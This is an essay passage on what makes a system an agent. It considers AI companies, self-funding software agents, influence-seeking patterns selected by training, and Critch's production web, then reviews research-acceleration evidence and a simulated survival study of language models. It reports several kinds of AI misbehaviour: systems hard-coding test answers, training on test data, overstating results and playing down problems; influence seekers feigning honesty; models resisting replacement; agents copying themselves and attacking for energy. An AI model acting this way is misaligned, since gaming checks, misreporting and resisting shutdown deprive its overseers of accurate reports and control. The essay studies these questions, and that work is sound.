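It also needs a scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the ranking. A hurricane releases heat at around $10^{14}$ watts, and an *E. coli* bacterium uses about $10^{-12}$. Ranking by energy would make the hurricane the greater agent by 26 orders of magnitude, but ranking by the number of activities a system can switch between would put the bacterium first.

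Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give a reason to doubt that any single scale is enough. Their simple bacterium has to find food and also keep its water balance, temperature and acidity within limits. It has to meet each of these conditions, and they can't be added into one total, because plenty of food doesn't help a cell that has taken in too much water and burst. Bickhard accepts something similar, since his hierarchy is only partially ordered and some pairs of systems can't be ranked.

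The most workable compromise is a scale on which agency comes in degrees but some systems score zero. A system's score could be $\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of combinations of conditions that it can tell apart and respond to with different activities that help it last. The candle has one activity, so it scores 0. The rock, the black hole and the convection cell would also score 0. A bacterium that only chose between swimming and tumbling would score 1, and one that made a two-way choice for each of Hamidi and Deacon's four needs would score 4.

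This excludes flames, but it means giving up on defining agents by physics alone. Someone still has to decide that a bacterium's swimming and tumbling count as two activities, while a fire's creeping along the ground and leaping between treetops count as one. One reason to decide this way is that sugar-like molecules can mislead a bacterium, while nothing comparable can mislead a fire. But whether a system can be misled depends on how it handles information, which no measurement of free energy or entropy production would reveal.

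## Firms, software and AI systems as self-sustaining agents

Unlike fires and bead trees, a language model can be misled, at least as easily as a bacterium can. But it does little to keep itself going. People build and repair its computers, pay for its electricity and decide when to switch it on. Kokotajlo meant his account of agents as chain reactions to explain AI systems, so it matters whether a program can be a chain reaction itself or only part of one.

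### Where the agent ends

An AI company sells its model's work, uses the income to buy computing power, trains a better model and sells more work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls this loop a flywheel. A boundary around the company contains the whole loop, but one around the model alone does not. The main accounts of agency treat the company and the model differently.

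| Account | Model alone | Company that sells its work |
|---|---|---|
| Resource loop that spreads | No, because the income goes to someone else | Yes, if its income covers its costs |
| Uses information to keep existing | Hardly, if people keep it running whatever it knows | Yes, since it would be more likely to fail if its customer records were swapped with another company's |
| Makes the parts it depends on, which decay without its activity | No, since a stored copy stays intact when nobody runs it | Partly, since it replaces staff and equipment but buys its chips |
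| Adapts if its actions have new effects | To some extent within a task, otherwise only if someone retrains it | Yes, for example by changing its prices |

If the company is the agent, the model is more like a part that can be replaced whenever the company has a better one, so the company can thrive even as every model it uses is retired. Expecting the company to protect itself therefore gives us no reason to expect the same of the model. The model might still resist replacement because, as Omohundro argues, it can't reach its goal once it is switched off, but that reason comes from the model's goal and not from its role in the company.

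Revenue is one measure of how fast the loop is growing. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and that Anthropic's share of the total has been rising. Such a shift can raise the combined growth rate even if neither company speeds up. Suppose one company grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with a tenth of its revenue but grows 10-fold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The smaller company overtakes the larger in the third year, as Kokotajlo would expect a much better fire to do.

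A company can have revenue without a surplus. If it spends $150 for every $100 it earns, it depends on its investors, just as a program depends on whoever pays for its electricity.

### Software that pays for itself

A program could also become self-sustaining without a company around it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor supplies everything. At the second, the program controls its own money, for example in a cryptocurrency wallet, and can expect to earn at least as much as it spends. Its costs come from running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, making payments and repeating failed attempts. Whoever owns the computer can still shut the program down, however much money it has. At the third level, the program copies itself to new computers faster than people remove the copies. At the fourth,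 it also revises its own code and strategies as conditions change.

The second and third levels have the same kind of threshold as a neutron chain reaction. Money also provides the common unit that Kokotajlo's definition lacked, at least for things that have a price.

Qu and colleagues cite one person's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 a week. These are two different systems, but one with both that income and that cost would have about $32 left for tools, servers and mistakes. One good week doesn't show that the income would last. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. Most agents with their own wallets relied on a single source of income, typically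 issuing joke cryptocurrencies.

A program at the fourth level would not produce itself in Barandiaran's sense, since people would make its chips. Qu and colleagues also assume that a developer sets its top-level goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, so it would be maintaining itself because someone had told it to. But if many such programs were copying themselves with small changes, only those that paid their bills would still be running after a few years, whatever goals their developers had written.

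### Patterns with no single planner

Selection of this kind can also happen during training. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) worried about patterns that try to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because a good score gets people to use it. If developers start to favour systems that seem honest, it has a reason to seem honest. Developers can then remove it only if they understand it better than it understands their tests.

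Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He thought it might be often, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking and only a narrow range of goals match what the developers intend. This is a counting argument, and it has the same weakness as counting reward functions, since training doesn't pick goals at random. Christiano also suggested that, because training changes a system gradually, the system may learn to do roughly what its developers want before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively.

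Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a version of this called a "deployment influence seeker", which wants people to select it for use even if it has to give up reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely write the expected answers to tests into their code, train on test data and play down problems. This is evidence that they try to score well. To find out whether they also want influence, researchers would need a case in which a system could gain influence only by accepting a lower score.

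An influence-seeking pattern is a way of behaving that developers copy from one model to the next because it does well, so it depends on them much as a virus depends on its host. It has no body and fails every test of self-production, but it fits Kokotajlo's broader definition. Christiano's concern applies equally to a single computer and a whole economy, so the pattern doesn't need a planner at its centre.

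In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines an economy of this kind, which he calls the production web. Companies start using AI software to manage their staff, and those that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction and power, until together they need nothing from companies outside the web. People get cheap goods for a while, but eventually the web uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

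Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In the second, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in the third, the banks automate instead of being bypassed. He concludes that the main cause is competitive pressure rather than any one company. He compares the situation to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

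He chose not to call such processes agents because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth. For anyone who wants to, he offered an informal test. The process should have a boundary that cuts across those of the people and companies that carry it out, and it should keep working if someone interferes with one of them. By that test the production web is an agent. It also comes closer to organisational closure than a single AI company does, because it includes the suppliers of its machines and materials. Today's economy would pass too, since it also makes most of what it needs and survives the failure of individual companies, and it differs from the production web mainly in that it still needs people.

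Whether or not the web counts as an agent, the story implies that making each AI system safe might not be enough, because a company that held back would lose business to one that didn't. Critch would also try to reduce the competitive pressure. The evidence is mixed on whether competition weakens safety as reliably as he suggests, since he cites policy research that found industries in which it had raised safety standards.

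### Forecasts about AI agents

In 2022, Kokotajlo made two forecasts, neither with a date, that bear on whether AI systems will form such loops. He expected that selecting for powerful, general systems would produce agents unless developers made sacrifices to prevent it. He also expected AI agents to outcompete people who use AI as a tool, because the agents can use the same tools. In chess, teams of a human and a computer were once better than the best computers, but he had heard that the human now mostly gets in the way.

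The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and game development. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. The rise supports the first forecast, since a general-purpose model can now complete about two in five of these projects to a professional standard. But it isn't a clean test, because developers deliberately trained their models to act as agents, and nobody knows how much of the rise selection for general ability alone would have produced.

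The index is weaker evidence about a self-feeding loop, because people choose the projects and pay for the computing. Still, a higher success rate could determine whether an agent breaks even. If a project pays $100 on success and each attempt costs $30, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time loses $27.50 per project on average, while one that succeeds 41.3% of the time gains $11.30. The index doesn't test the second forecast either. That would require comparing the agent with a professional who has the same AI and could keep its good work and fix the rest.

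AI research is a more direct test of a loop, since a model that helps with it is helping to build its successor. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much models were doing this. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period without AI's help.

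METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate of 80%.

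These results are good evidence that AI progress now feeds back into itself, but they don't show that the feedback could continue without people. A lump of uranium with a steady outside source of neutrons shows the difference. If each neutron leads on average to $k$ more, and $k$ is less than 1, the total for each neutron from the source is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

With $k = 0.5$ the total is 2, so the feedback doubles the number of neutrons, but the reaction dies out if someone removes the source. Similarly, a doubled pace of research could come from a loop that stops when people stop contributing. The estimate also compares two average rates of improvement, so it can't distinguish a single jump from the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper.

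In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Two models that had not seen the human method ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

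In a study by Kirgis and colleagues that July, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. This may reconcile METR's finding with the other two. AI can speed up a laboratory by doing the engineering while people still supply most of the ideas.

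For now, people with AI tools seem to do better at AI research than AI agents alone, so the fastest loop anyone has measured still includes people. One training method and two papers are a small sample, and the result doesn't refute Kokotajlo's second forecast, which was about the long run.

### Language models in a simulated struggle for food

If people stopped supplying what AI systems need, would the systems try to get it for themselves? Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models into a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step if it stays still, 2 if it moves and 150 to make a copy of itself. A food source provides 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. The prompt includes these rules and the options to share energy with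 other agents or kill them for it, but no instruction to survive.

The models gathered much more than they needed. GPT-4.1, alone on the grid, collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, when moving at every step would have used only 400. GPT-4o-mini made copies of itself without being asked to, and its population grew exponentially. In a later trial with a limit on the population, agents running GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of food, while those running GPT-4o kept exploring.

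Masumori and Ikegami also put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. In some trials they added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they ordered a single agent to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area and warned it the poison was deadly.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
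|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |

The third column of percentages is for the ordinary prompt. The table leaves out GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which never attacked and obeyed the order a third of the time.

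These percentages are consistent with only six trials of each kind, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials and then in one of six. Even if the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a real survival instinct, since they became rarer when the situation was only a game. It seems more likely that the model was imitating human writing. People in stories about starvation sometimes kill for food, and people playing a game usually have less reason to, so a model that imitates human writing would also attack less often in a game. The agent needed energy just as much in both versions, so that need doesn't explain the difference.

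The poison experiment is ambiguous too. Avoiding the poison could help an agent complete the task as well as survive, because a dead agent can't fetch treasure. The three models that always obeyed got only about half as far north as they did on a safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them on the way. Masumori and Ikegami warn that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and always obeyed.

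Their explanation is that the models learned this behaviour from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. This is plausible, and it would make the behaviour an imitation of survival. It isn't self-maintenance, because the energy is only a number in the simulation. When it reaches zero, the program stops querying the model for that agent's next move, and the model itself is unharmed.

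Other experiments make the scarcity more realistic. In *Metabolic Self-Organization*, a small language model has a limited energy budget, and generating text, which is how it thinks, uses some of it. The experimenters still set the budget, however. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) puts 100 language-model agents in a town for 26 simulated weeks and records every payment, so that money can't appear from nowhere. This is the sort of conservation law that tailcalled found missing from models of agents. The records also let us compare the agents with people, for example in how much of a windfall they spend, which is typically between 20% and 50% for human households.

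Researchers could separate imitation from self-maintenance by varying what agents are told about running out of energy independently of what actually happens to them. One group would read that they will die without energy, though nothing would happen to them if they ran out. A second group would read nothing about death, but each agent would get less running time as its energy fell and could learn this from experience. An imitator should gather more energy in the first group, while a system that maintains itself should gather more in the second.

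A program might keep itself going very effectively if it both had to earn its running costs and had learned from human writing to look after itself. This behaviour would have started as imitation, but the program would need it to keep running.

### Motives and hardware

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that such a program would not want to survive, and that no ordinary digital system has motives of its own. His argument relies on "mortal computation", in which the software can't be separated from the hardware and dies with it. A digital computer suppresses the small random fluctuations in its transistors to produce clear ones and zeros, so the same program gives the same results on any working machine. Kiefer argues that in a living body such fluctuations help produce the animal's behavior, so its thinking and its use of energy are a single process. He compares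 a computer to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire has its own energy, but somebody else chose the message, and any other source of light could display it.

Kiefer thinks this explains why AI systems exploit flaws in their rewards, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its camera. People sometimes do similar things with drugs, but they can also come to want something different. He thinks a digital agent has no grounds for changing its most basic goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already has. He admits that people may also judge such changes by what they currently want, but replies that living things have no level of control that is fixed in principle.

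Hamidi and Deacon similarly contrast an AI system, whose reward is supplied by an engineer, with an organism, whose particular goals, such as finding food, serve its own persistence. *AGI Needs Hunger* also holds that current AI systems are unmotivated, but attributes this to a lack of scarcity. Scarcity is an easier condition to meet. A program that had to earn its electricity would have a kind of hunger, but Kiefer would still say it had no motives if it ran on ordinary chips.

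The functional reply is that an internal state is a motive, whatever it is made of, if it sets a goal, measures progress towards it and keeps directing behaviour as circumstances change. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes motivation in roughly this way and doesn't require a living body. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly treats whether AI systems have beliefs and other stable states of this kind as a largely empirical question. On this view, researchers could settle the matter by looking for such states inside a model and changing them to see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

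This reply is the stronger one for explaining and predicting behaviour. It is also hard to see why random fluctuations would make a motive someone's own. Many language models already choose their words partly at random, and taking the random numbers from hardware noise wouldn't obviously give them desires. Kiefer answers that in living things the variability runs through the whole system, from single cells upwards. Computers differ from living things in this respect, but he still has to show that this kind of variability is what makes a motive someone's own.

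He treats fire as a minimal form of life because it keeps going from within, and he thinks agency covers roughly the same things as life. His view therefore has the unusual consequence that a candle flame has a little of the agency that a digital system lacks, even if that system can run a company. He accepts a similar result for plankton, which he says share with people the basic capacity to value things.

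Even if Kiefer is right, a system without motives could gather resources. He expects digital systems to keep growing in cognitive power because they can share what they learn easily and without loss. Kokotajlo's example of 100,000 copies that pool their experience relies on the same advantage. Kiefer also thinks the most serious immediate danger is that people will trust systems that only appear to be coherent agents.
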